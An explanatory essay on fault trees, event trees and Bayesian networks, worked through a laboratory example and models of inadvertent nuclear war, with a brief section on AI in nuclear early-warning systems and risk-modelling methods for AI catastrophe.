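# Fault-tree and Bayesian network models of nuclear war and pandemics as templates for modelling AI catastrophe

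## What are fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the chance of a disaster that has happened rarely or never. Analysts break the disaster into smaller events, give each event a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall risk. Engineers developed the method for missiles and nuclear reactors. Since the 1980s, researchers and government analysts have applied it to nuclear war, bioterrorism and pandemics. People who model AI catastrophe now use it too, including some who built the earlier models.

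Most of these models start as a diagram. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from a starting event, through branching steps, to different outcomes. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it.

Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks all address the same questions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed defining risk as a "set of triplets". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, expresses the triplet as three questions, listed in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016): what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A probability means little without a time period, because a danger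 with a 1 percent chance per year has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a century. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) includes a time horizon among its principles of good risk analysis.

### From missiles to reactors

Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962, in a safety study of the launch controls of Minuteman, an American intercontinental nuclear missile. Boeing adopted the technique the next year. According to Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, the company's contract required it to use fault trees to determine the probabilities of inadvertent launches, caused by equipment failures, and of faulty launches, caused by malfunctions or improper flight instructions. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) reports that three trees were enough for the whole missile: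 one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of the motor and one for a faulty launch.

The nuclear industry had been trying to do something similar for years, with little success. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, proposed estimating the chance of disaster from the "chain of events" that would lead to it. According to Bartel, the effort stalled because the staff had trouble imagining every way a reactor could fail, and because the company's statisticians understood too little about reactors and its engineers too little about statistics. In the mid-1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in a hundred million and one in ten million billion per year. The Commission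 did not believe this estimate, and its staff attributed much of the error to accidents in which a single cause disables several components at once.

In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with fault trees. He warned that the results might not be very accurate. More than fifty people worked for three years on the Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, which was the first full-scale PRA. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still uses the study as its model for breaking a complex failure into observable events.

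A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods in 1978 but found that it had understated its uncertainties, handled earthquakes, fires and human error poorly, and oversold its results in the executive summary. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of that summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of cooling water and a series of operator errors. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and the accident brought PRA back into favour. The agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, concludes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* that fault trees were good at exposing unsuspected weak points, but that their odds were realistic only with enough data and with engineers imaginative enough to find the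 important accident sequences.

### Gates and shared causes

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A laboratory handles a dangerous virus, and someone occasionally spills some. Two safeguards are then meant to keep the virus inside: an exhaust fan that draws air inward through filters, and an airlock. Each fails one time in ten, and the virus escapes only if both fail.

In a fault tree, the escape is the top event, the disaster whose probability the model estimates. Below it is an AND gate, which produces its output only if all its inputs occur. The inputs here are "fan fails" and "airlock fails". If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, giving 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one escape in a hundred spills.

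If either failure alone had been enough to let the virus out, the tree would have needed an OR gate, whose output occurs if at least one input does. The chance that both safeguards hold is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance that at least one fails is 0.19. Analysts often add the input probabilities instead, which here gives 0.2. Vesely and colleagues call this the rare-event approximation, and it gives a slight overestimate, by up to about ten percent when each probability is below 0.1. Under the rule in Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, analysts use an OR gate if an event would by itself cause the next event up. Otherwise, they work out what is necessary and sufficient to cause it, and use an AND gate.

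Now suppose that the fan and the airlock share a power supply. In 4 percent of spills the power is out and both fail. In the other 96 percent, each fails independently 6.25 percent of the time. Testing either safeguard alone would not reveal any change, because each still fails one time in ten overall (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.1). But the chance that both fail is now 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 × 0.0625 = 0.04375, so the risk of an escape has more than quadrupled.

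Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Bartel's example is two pumps that break down because of the same bad maintenance. The general rule for an AND gate is therefore P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where the last term is the probability of B once A has happened. In the laboratory that term is 0.4375, more than four times the 0.1 that an analyst would use if they assumed independence. Vesely and colleagues warn that where every route to the top event needs two or more failures, a calculation that assumes independence may come out "very much below the true values". They would use such numbers to compare designs but would not trust them as absolute risks. Their warning matters for estimates of the yearly probability of a nuclear war, which is an absolute risk.

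A fault tree can include a shared cause if the analyst thinks of it. The laboratory's tree would have an OR gate at the top, with "power cut" on one side and "fan breaks AND airlock jams" on the other. These are the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event, and listing them shows that a power cut alone is enough. Plain gates are less suited to a cause that only raises the chance of failure, such as a heatwave that makes the fan twice as likely to stall. Vesely and colleagues also stress that a fault tree covers the faults its analyst finds most credible, not everything that could go wrong.

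### Sequences

Fault trees show little about the order of events or what happens afterwards, so analysts draw an event tree to show these. The laboratory's tree starts with a spill and branches on whether the fan works, then on whether the airlock holds. The probability of each branch depends on the branches before it. The airlock fails 6.25 percent of the time when the fan is running, because the power must then be on, and 43.75 percent of the time when the fan has stopped. Multiplying the probabilities along each path shows how often each of the four outcomes occurs. Both safeguards hold in 84.4 percent of spills, only the fan fails in 5.6 percent, only the airlock fails in another 5.6 percent, and both fail and the virus gets out in 4.4 percent.

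More steps could follow, such as whether a passer-by catches the virus and whether doctors notice in time, and each ending could have its own death toll. This makes event trees the natural way to model how bad an event would be. But the number of endings grows quickly, and ten yes-or-no steps already produce 1,024.

Analysts typically combine the two kinds of tree, laying out the sequence of events as an event tree and using fault trees to work out how likely each safety system in it is to fail (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). A bow-tie diagram joins the two, with a fault tree of causes to the left of a critical event and an event tree of consequences to the right.

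### Dependence and evidence

A Bayesian network of the same laboratory has three nodes: the power supply, the fan and the airlock. Arrows run from the power supply to each of the other two. A table lists the probabilities.

| Power during the spill | Chance of this state | Chance that the fan fails | Chance that the airlock fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| On | 96% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

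Without further information, the network gives the same 4.4 percent chance of an escape as before. Its advantage is in updating probabilities when new information arrives. Suppose a technician hears of a spill and sees that the fan has stopped. In 10,000 spills the fan would fail 1,000 times, and 400 of those failures would be due to a power cut, so the probability that the power is out rises from 4 percent to 40 percent. The probability that the airlock has failed rises from 10 percent to 43.75 percent, although nobody has checked it yet. If the technician then finds the airlock working, the probability of a power cut drops to zero. These updates follow Bayes' rule. Evidence about an effect changes the probability of its cause, which in turn changes the probability of the cause's other effects.

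Evidence can also mislead. The National Academies point out that an update has to allow for false alarms and missed warnings. In a Bayesian network, this means adding a node, such as a warning light, with a table showing how often the light comes on for no reason.

The tables are also the weak point. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, and for rare disasters experts have to estimate most of them. Jackson and colleagues list the computing load and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the method's limits. Touzet and colleagues add that the arrows are a strong assumption that is hard to validate.

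A Bayesian network also cannot contain a feedback loop. Suppose that every escape makes the laboratory's managers stricter, that strict managers make spills rarer, and that a few quiet years make managers lax again. The arrows would form a circle, which the network does not allow because each variable's table takes its causes as given, and in a circle no variable comes first. Modellers can get round this by giving every variable a separate copy for each year, so that this year's escapes influence next year's managers, but the network grows quickly. Another technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), describes a system as controllers and feedback and searches for unsafe commands. It identifies hazards but does not assign them probabilities.

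An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for how good or bad the outcomes are. The laboratory's owner might add a decision, "buy a generator", and a node for the damage from an escape, say 10 million dollars. A generator that removed every power cut would lower the chance of an escape from 4.4 percent to 0.4 percent per spill, which saves about 400,000 dollars per spill on average. Whether that justifies the generator depends partly on the owner's attitude to risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that an average loss is not enough for a decision maker who fears the extremes more than the average. Influence diagrams can also include the decisions of opponents. One of her examples links the choices of a government and an insurgent group, each influencing the other's next move.

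### Rates, and two kinds of uncertainty

The numbers so far are per spill. To get a risk per year, the analyst needs to know how often spills happen. Suppose they occur independently of one another at an average rate of two a year, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Multiplying that rate by the 0.04375 chance of an escape per spill gives 0.0875 escapes a year, or about one every eleven years.

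A rate differs from a probability because it can exceed 1. Over twenty years, for example, this rate gives 1.75 expected escapes. To convert a yearly rate r into a probability, we can divide a year into n short intervals, each with a chance r/n of an event. The chance that no interval contains an event is (1 − r/n)^n, which approaches e^(−r) as the intervals shrink. The chance of at least one event in t years is therefore 1 − e^(−rt). For the laboratory, that is 8.4 percent in one year and 58 percent in ten. An analyst who had overlooked the shared power supply would have calculated 18 percent in ten. For small risks the rate and the probability are nearly equal, which is why people often use the words interchangeably with little error.

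The formula assumes a constant rate, but Boeing's guide already cautioned that an aircraft engine fails more often at full power than when idling. Paté-Cornell cites a study of the coast where an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. Records going back to the year 840 suggest that very large earthquakes there have become more frequent, so the study gives the risk for both a constant rate and a rising one.

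The inputs are uncertain too. The power might be out in 2 percent of spills, or in 7 percent. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst replaces each single number with a range of values and specifies how likely each value is. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. One run might draw a 2 percent chance of a power cut and a 5 percent chance that each safeguard breaks by itself, which gives a 2.2 percent chance of an escape. The next might draw 7 and 8 percent, which gives 7.6 percent. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the result is, given the uncertainty in the inputs. The method cannot correct carelessly chosen ranges, and drawing each input separately again assumes that the inputs are independent.

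Those ranges express lack of knowledge, which risk analysts call epistemic uncertainty, as distinct from chance variation, which they call aleatory uncertainty. Paté-Cornell illustrates the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of one in six and only the throw is uncertain. If it may be loaded, the probabilities are uncertain too. More throws would settle whether the die is loaded, but nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, however much they study it.

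This distinction affects the probability of repeated failures. Suppose we know that the fan has a 10 percent chance of failing at each spill, independently of the others. The chance that it fails at two spills in a row is then 1 percent. Now suppose the fan is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 20 percent of the time, and nobody knows which. The average failure probability is still 10 percent, but the chance of two failures in a row is half of 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 percent. Uncertainty about the fan makes the two failures correlated, just as the power supply made failures of the safeguards correlated. A single averaged probability hides this, and a single curve of possible losses can too. For high-stakes decisions, Touzet and colleagues therefore favour a family of risk curves, whose spread shows how far the experts or the data disagree.

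## How do models turn false alarms into a yearly probability of nuclear war?

Inadvertent nuclear war is a nuclear launch by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack. It has never happened, but the false alarms that could lead to it have been frequent, and for some years the American military released counts of its own. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used those counts to estimate the yearly probability of such a war between the United States and Russia. Their model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that every later safeguard fails.

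### From a sensor to the president

The United States watches for missiles with satellites, which detect hot exhaust, and radars, which track objects in flight. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses the warnings, can call three types of conference. A signal from one type of sensor is a low-level alarm and prompts a Missile Display Conference, where operators check the information. If another type of sensor seems to confirm the signal, the alarm becomes serious and NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence in the warning, it calls a Missile Attack Conference. This top-level alarm brings in the president, who must decide whether to launch before incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated response.

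Two incidents show that alarms can stop at different stages. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the warning on. Barrett and colleagues class this as a serious alarm that went no further. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. They class this as a top-level alarm, the only one they know of in either country, after which Russia's leaders decided not to launch.

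The rules are looser in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD in effect gave intelligence reports the same weight as satellites and radar, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. When intelligence already points to an attack, one false signal from one sensor is therefore enough. NORAD also worried that a sensor that suddenly went dead might have been sabotaged, so in a crisis it could treat the loss of signal as a sign of attack.

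### The tree and its inputs

The top event is a launch by either country in response to mistaken signs of attack. An OR gate below it separates launches in calm times from launches in crises. Under each, an AND gate requires a mistaken serious alarm, its promotion to the top level, and a decision to launch.

The fault tree includes three kinds of false signal. The first is the usual false alarm, from causes such as weather, animals and faulty computer chips. The second is a nuclear terrorist attack, which could look like an attack by the other country. The third occurs in a crisis, when a low-level alarm counts as serious if operators cannot explain it before leaders have to decide.

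As in any fault tree built on rates, OR gates add and AND gates multiply. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is therefore

x = Σᵢ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

where xᵢ is the yearly rate of one kind of false signal and each p is the chance of a further condition that has to hold. For unexplained low-level alarms, one such condition is that the alarm outlasts the decision time. The model gives operators an average of y minutes to explain an alarm, with a best guess of 3.5, and the chance that they are still unsure after w minutes is e^(−w/y). Russian leaders in a crisis would have about 16 minutes to respond to an apparent launch from the American mainland, and by then only 1 percent of alarms would remain unexplained. If the missile seemed to come from a submarine near the Russian coast, they would have less than a minute. After half a minute, 87 percent of alarms would remain unexplained.

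The alarm rates come from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. NORAD recorded between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year, along with two serious alarms in each of three years and none in the other four. For each run, the model draws at random from these yearly figures, which it also applies to Russia.

Barrett and colleagues put the chance of a crisis between 0 and 6 percent a year, with 2 percent the most likely value. Two percent corresponds to one crisis in fifty years, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and 6 percent to three. In the model, a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. Multiplying the average yearly chance by the average length gives about fourteen hours of crisis per year on average. The rate of nuclear terrorism comes from Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of security experts. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs the fault tree 10,000 times, drawing new input values each time.

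### A probability for something that has never happened

No count exists for the last steps in the tree, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. Dividing zero launches by the number of opportunities would give a probability of zero, which nobody believes after one or two opportunities. Barrett and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of the unknown probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If p is the chance of a launch at each opportunity, the chance of n opportunities without a launch is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior by this and rescaling, so that the total probability is 1, gives

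f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n

The mean of this curve is 1/(n + 2), which is one half with no opportunities on record, one third after one, and one hundredth after 98.

In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues set n = 1 for a launch decision in calm times, because they count only the Norwegian rocket. They set n = 0 for a launch decision in a crisis, so the uniform prior stays unchanged and the average chance that leaders would launch is one half. For whether a serious alarm is promoted to the top level, n is the estimated number of serious alarms so far.

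For the usual false alarms in calm times, the calculation starts with NORAD's six serious alarms in seven years, which is 0.86 a year, or 1.71 for two countries. The model assumes that today's warning procedures have been in place since about 1975, and 37 years at that rate produce about 63 serious alarms. If none was promoted, the mean chance of promotion is 1/65. The mean chance that a promoted alarm leads to a launch is 1/3. The yearly rate is then 1.71 × 1/65 × 1/3 = 0.0088, or about one mistaken launch every 114 years. The full model draws zero or two alarms a year instead of using the average, but its published means also imply about 0.01 mistaken launches a year in calm times.

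The number of alarms has little effect on this result. With ten times as many serious alarms a year, the rate would be 0.009, and with a tenth as many it would be about 0.007. More alarms mean more chances for a mistake, but also more alarms that officers have safely dismissed in the past, and the two effects nearly cancel. The rate is therefore roughly one divided by 37 years, times the one-third chance of a launch. Barrett and colleagues noticed the same effect when they varied the alarm rates for the whole period, with the estimated risk falling by less than the alarms did.

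The choice of prior matters far more. Statisticians often replace the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. Someone might also start by assuming that leaders would be very reluctant to launch in calm times. A prior with an average launch probability of 10 percent has the same effect as adding eight imaginary refusals to the record, and one with an average of 1 percent has the same effect as adding 98.

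| Prior | Mean chance of promotion | Mean chance of launch | Mistaken launches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform for both steps, as in the model | 1/65 | 1/3 | 0.0088 |
| Jeffreys for both steps | 1/128 | 1/4 | 0.0033 |
| Uniform for promotion, average of 10% for launch | 1/65 | 1/11 | 0.0024 |
| Uniform for promotion, average of 1% for launch | 1/65 | 1/101 | 0.0003 |

Every row uses the same evidence, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty. Because there is only one case on record, the probability assigned to the launch decision mostly reflects the modeller's prior opinion of national leaders.

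Even that single case is in dispute. Russia Matters, a Harvard-based website on Russian affairs, reports that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, thinks people have seriously exaggerated the danger of the 1995 incident. Barrett concedes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016) that the available history does not clearly show that Russia's top leaders ever took the rocket for a missile. If the incident was not a top-level alarm, the formula gives a higher risk, because n for the launch decision falls to zero, which raises the mean chance of a launch to one half and the calm-time rate to 0.013.

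If the alarm did reach the top level instead, at least one serious alarm was promoted, but the model uses the formula for zero promotions at that step. Under a uniform prior, one promotion in 63 gives a mean of 2/65, which doubles the calm-time rate to 0.018. The model mixes the two readings of 1995, and using either one consistently gives a higher figure.

### What the model found

Barrett and colleagues ran the model in two versions, because analysts disagree about whether any leader would believe a warning of attack in calm times. The base version allows launches in calm times, and the other allows them only in crises. The table shows the yearly probability of a mistaken launch by either country.

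| | Launches possible in calm times | Launches only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Median if one country moves its submarines back | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Median if both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if one country is on lowered alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Median if both are | 0.005 | 0.001 |

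Across the 10,000 runs, the mean is 2 percent a year and the median is just under 1 percent, because a few runs with pessimistic draws pull the mean up. A reader who wants one number has to choose between them. In the base version, the upper end of the 90 percent range is 350 times the lower end.

About half of the mean risk in the base version arises during crises, which occupy only fourteen hours a year on average. An hour of crisis is therefore roughly six hundred times as dangerous in the model as an hour of calm. The other half arises during calm periods, which suggests that the many earlier analysts who considered only crises missed much of the risk. But this half depends on the contested assumption that leaders might believe an alarm even when there was no crisis.

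The submarine result follows from the decision times. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other had done so, leaders would have about as long to respond to a submarine's missiles as to those launched from land. Operators could then explain nearly all low-level alarms in time. This would cut the median risk by two thirds in the base version and by nine tenths if launches happen only in crises. Barrett and colleagues mention that one country might exploit the agreement by secretly moving its submarines close again for a surprise attack, but the model does not include this new danger.

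Podvig proposed part-time lowered alert, in which each country would take its missiles off alert at times that the other could not detect, so that neither could safely choose a moment to strike. Barrett and colleagues assume that a false alarm during those periods would not lead to a launch, so being off alert half the time removes about half the risk almost by definition. It is uncertain whether the periods would stay secret. If one country learned to detect them before the other did, it might be tempted to strike first, and the model has no branch for that.

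### Testing the model

Barrett and colleagues checked their estimate against the absence of war. If the yearly probability of a mistaken launch is u, the chance of 37 years without one is (1 − u)^37, which falls to 5 percent when u is about 0.08. A model with a mean above 0.08 would be hard to reconcile with the record, but their mean is well below that.

The test is weak, as they partly acknowledge. At the model's mean of 2 percent a year, the chance of 37 quiet years is 47 percent. At the bottom of its range, 0.02 percent a year, the chance is 99 percent. The quiet years are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower figure, although the two figures differ by a factor of a hundred.

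The model also could not easily have failed this test. Its calm-time estimate already uses the 37 years without a promoted alarm, which keep it to about 0.009. Crises begin at an average rate of 0.027 a year, so even if every crisis ended in war, the total would be about 0.036, less than half the limit, leaving aside a small contribution from terrorism.

They also compare their median with a rough estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war from all causes. But they take their chance of a crisis from Hellman, so the two figures are not independent. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2018) applies Bayes' theorem to three pathways to nuclear war, including accident or misperception, and finds that the expected probability of war over the previous 66 years was above 50 percent. At a constant rate, that is a little over 1 percent a year.

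NORAD has released no alarm counts since the mid-1980s, so the model applies figures from 1977 to 1983 to the years up to 2013. It also assumes that Russia's sensors and procedures are similar enough to America's to use the same figures. Barrett and colleagues point out that surprising errors have continued. In 2007 a US aircraft mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and in 2010 launch crews lost contact with fifty missiles for 45 minutes. However, these incidents don't help estimate the rate of false alarms, because neither was one.

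The model also treats its inputs as independent of one another unless it specifies otherwise, and the figures for terrorism show how much this can matter. The median rate of top-level alarms due to nuclear terrorism is 0.0006 a year in the base version and 0.0000008 in the crisis-only version. The second rate is about 750 times lower, largely because a terrorist attack has to fall by chance within one of those fourteen hours. But a nuclear explosion in Washington or Moscow might well start a crisis, and terrorists might wait for one. Barrett and colleagues mention both possibilities but leave them out of the calculation.

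They expect some of their inputs to be too high, including the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism. But the tree also omits many ways the system could fail, which they expect to lower the total. They advise giving more weight to ranges and overall trends than to particular values, which favours the comparison of submarine patrols over the headline figure of 2 percent.

### The models of the 1980s

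The alarm counts come from Marsh's master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985). She obtained them from NORAD while she was a lieutenant in the US Navy. Low-level alarms rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors that needed testing, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria for calling a conference. NORAD recorded every launch it detected, so some of the "false alarms" were real missiles on test flights. Serious alarms stopped after 1980, and Marsh notes that the procedures for calling those conferences had changed. A random draw from the seven years ignores both the rise in low-level alarms and the end of serious ones.

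Marsh compared the risk under two launch policies. Under launch-on-warning, a country fires after one type of sensor reports an attack. She counted six serious alarms in six years, although her table covers seven, and concluded that a president could face a dangerous false alarm about once a year. Under launch-under-attack, satellites and radar both have to report the missiles. Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive independently at a combined rate of one a year, and that two would have to begin within 27 minutes of each other to leave time for a mistaken launch. The yearly probability is then 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051. The expected wait is about 19,467 years, which she regarded as a minimum.

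For a similar event, Barrett and colleagues' calm-time calculation above gives about 0.013 top-level alarms a year for each country, some 250 times Marsh's rate. Their figure is higher because a few dozen dismissed alarms cannot by themselves demonstrate a probability as low as hers. Marsh reached her rate by assuming that the sensors fail independently, but her own data give reason to doubt this. In all six serious alarms, the displays at the sensor sites showed no sign of a launch, so the fault lay in the equipment that handled the sites' reports. In the best-known cases, as Barrett describes them, a training tape played on NORAD's warning computers in 1979 and a faulty chip signalled an attack in 1980. Requiring satellites and radar to agree does not protect against a computer fault that produces false reports from both. Reactor engineers had struggled with this problem, known as common-cause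 failure, two decades earlier. Officers protected the United States from these false alarms by telephoning the sites to check.

Marsh was right to insist on such people. She criticised a model by the mathematician Bernard Bereanu that connected the American and Soviet warning and launch systems, so that one false alarm would set off the whole chain automatically. She made a similar objection to work by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, in which retaliation followed automatically if an alarm took too long to resolve.

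Sennott and Crissey then worked with the political scientist Michael Wallace on the danger in a crisis, which Marsh's peacetime calculation had left out. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) found that missiles with short flight times would leave leaders almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one, unless they adopted launch-on-warning. Under that policy, about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They did not estimate how often such crises happen. With the later model's best guess of one crisis in fifty years, their figure implies such an alarm about once a century, without accounting for the chance that a leader decides to wait.

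Barrett and colleagues therefore took their alarm counts from Marsh, their decision times from Wallace and colleagues, and their crisis rate from Hellman. They added the branch for calm periods, terrorism, and the uncertainty ranges.

### Trees without numbers

Barrett wrote a 2016 report during a fellowship at the RAND Corporation. It contains three fault trees but no probabilities. One is a version of the 2013 tree. Another shows a path to nuclear war that doesn't require a sensor to fail. It begins with a conventional war near Russia's borders, in which American forces unintentionally cross a Russian threshold for using nuclear weapons, for example by bombing command posts that also control nuclear weapons. Russia responds with a small nuclear weapon, and the war escalates.

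The remaining tree concerns Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system designed to allow retaliation after a strike had killed the country's leaders. It could cause a mistaken launch only if it exists in working order, Russian leaders perceive a crisis and switch it on, its sensors register an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow at about the time that communications fail, and the officer in the bunker lets the launch proceed. The explosion could be a terrorist bomb or a meteor. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the force of a kiloton or more, though very few do so near Moscow. Analysts disagree about how much of the system the Soviet Union ever deployed. Because that information is secret, any probability that the system exists in working order would be a guess, and leaving that node blank seems reasonable.

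The report also undermines the assumption that Russia's warning system resembles America's. Between 1987 and 1996, the Soviet Union and then Russia had eight or nine early-warning satellites in elongated orbits and one in a fixed position above the equator. From 2014 until November 2015, Russia had no working early-warning satellites. Without satellites, there are no false alarms from them, but a nervous leader also cannot use them to confirm that no missiles have left American silos. The 2013 tree does not include this kind of reassurance.

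One of Barrett's scenarios shows how a single cause could weaken both types of sensor. Low oil prices leave Russia without the money to repair a failing radar or replace a lost satellite. Another satellite then reports flares near American missile fields, but space debris destroys it before operators can check the report, and the loss of contact looks like sabotage.

A more recent source for the American side is a 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, finds that the military still relied on agreement between infrared satellites and radar for warnings of an attack on North America. For short-range missiles in regional wars, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Both kinds of warning use the same satellites and ground stations, so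 Hayes warns that a fault could affect both. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports, but it "can never be eliminated". The released text has no alarm counts to replace those from 1983.

### Artificial intelligence in early warning

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the hope that AI in warning systems will reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by processing large amounts of sensor data quickly. In the 2013 model, software that halved serious alarms from now on would halve the calm-time risk, because the record of past dismissals would stay the same. But the alarms that got past the software would probably be the more convincing ones, and officers might trust them more because the software had passed them. This could raise the chances of promotion and launch, and there are no past cases from which to estimate those new chances.

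AI could also remove a safeguard. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that China is interested in fusing data from different sensors and is optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It argues that this may undermine the practice of requiring separate confirmation from two types of sensor. In a fault tree, a program that merges the satellite and radar data replaces an AND gate with a single component, so one error in that component is enough to cause a false alarm.

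Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to apply the methods of reactor safety to such systems. They sketch an event tree that begins when an AI system generates false threat data. Its branches cover whether backup systems correct the data, whether operators check them against the original sensors, and whether the error leads to a recommendation to strike. They suggest that nuclear-armed states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year. The lower end of the 2013 model's 90 percent range, 0.0002, is 2,000 times that limit.

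Saltini and Pan put no probabilities on the branches, but invented ones can illustrate what it would take to meet the limit. Suppose that an AI system produces one false threat a year, that the backups miss one in a thousand, that operators miss one in a thousand of the rest, and that leaders act on one in ten of those that reach them. The yearly risk is then one in ten million, which is exactly the limit. If the operators come to trust the AI system so much that they miss one error in ten when the backups agree with it, the risk rises a hundredfold. Saltini and Pan warn of this kind of excessive trust, and they accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. A clean record could not show whether the limit is being met, because under the uniform prior the mean would fall to one in ten million only after about ten million years without a launch.

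## Can the probability of nuclear war, or of an AI catastrophe, be quantified at all?

Some specialists reject these calculations altogether, not just their inputs. The dispute intensified in October 2022, when Russian troops were retreating in Ukraine and commentators' estimates of the chance of nuclear war ranged from 10 to 25 percent. In response, Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* advised analysts to stop giving such numbers and think about how a war might start.

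### No wars to count

According to Brookings, Podvig argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so turning it into a probability is meaningless. Stein (2024), in *How impossible is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?*, likewise holds that an estimate of likelihood is valid only with enough cases to form a probability distribution, and no conventional war has ever turned nuclear through miscalculation.

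Both arguments use the frequentist meaning of probability, how often something happens over a long run of similar cases. Baum replied to Podvig that probability can also mean a degree of belief, which people revise as evidence comes in. This Bayesian meaning can apply to an event that will happen only once. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) illustrates this with baseball. The Cleveland Indians had won two World Series in 114 years, a rate of 1.8 percent, but bookmakers gave them a one-in-six chance in 2018 because the team was good that year.

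Comparing nuclear forecasters to bookmakers gives the forecasters too much credit, because nobody can check their forecasts against a long record of outcomes. Bookmakers set odds on thousands of games, so anyone can check whether teams given a one-in-six chance win about a sixth of the time.

Some probability estimates can be rejected even without a track record, because they are inconsistent with each other. Wiblin, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests asking several linked questions at once of people who say that the chance of an unprecedented event such as total nuclear war is 50/50. Someone might answer 50 percent for the next fifty years, 50 percent for the fifty years after that, and 50 percent for the whole century. Those answers are consistent only if a war in either half of the century guarantees one in the other half. This test only exposes careless answers,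 since a person can consistently believe that the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

Near misses provide more information about the probability of nuclear war than the absence of war does. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. Sixty-six tails in a row reveal little about the chance of heads, but we learn more if the coin teetered on its edge before falling. His other example is the Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000 and so looked like the safest airliner in the world. However, its tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank, so anyone counting partial failures could have seen the danger. In the fatal crash, a tyre burst, the tank ruptured and the fuel caught fire.

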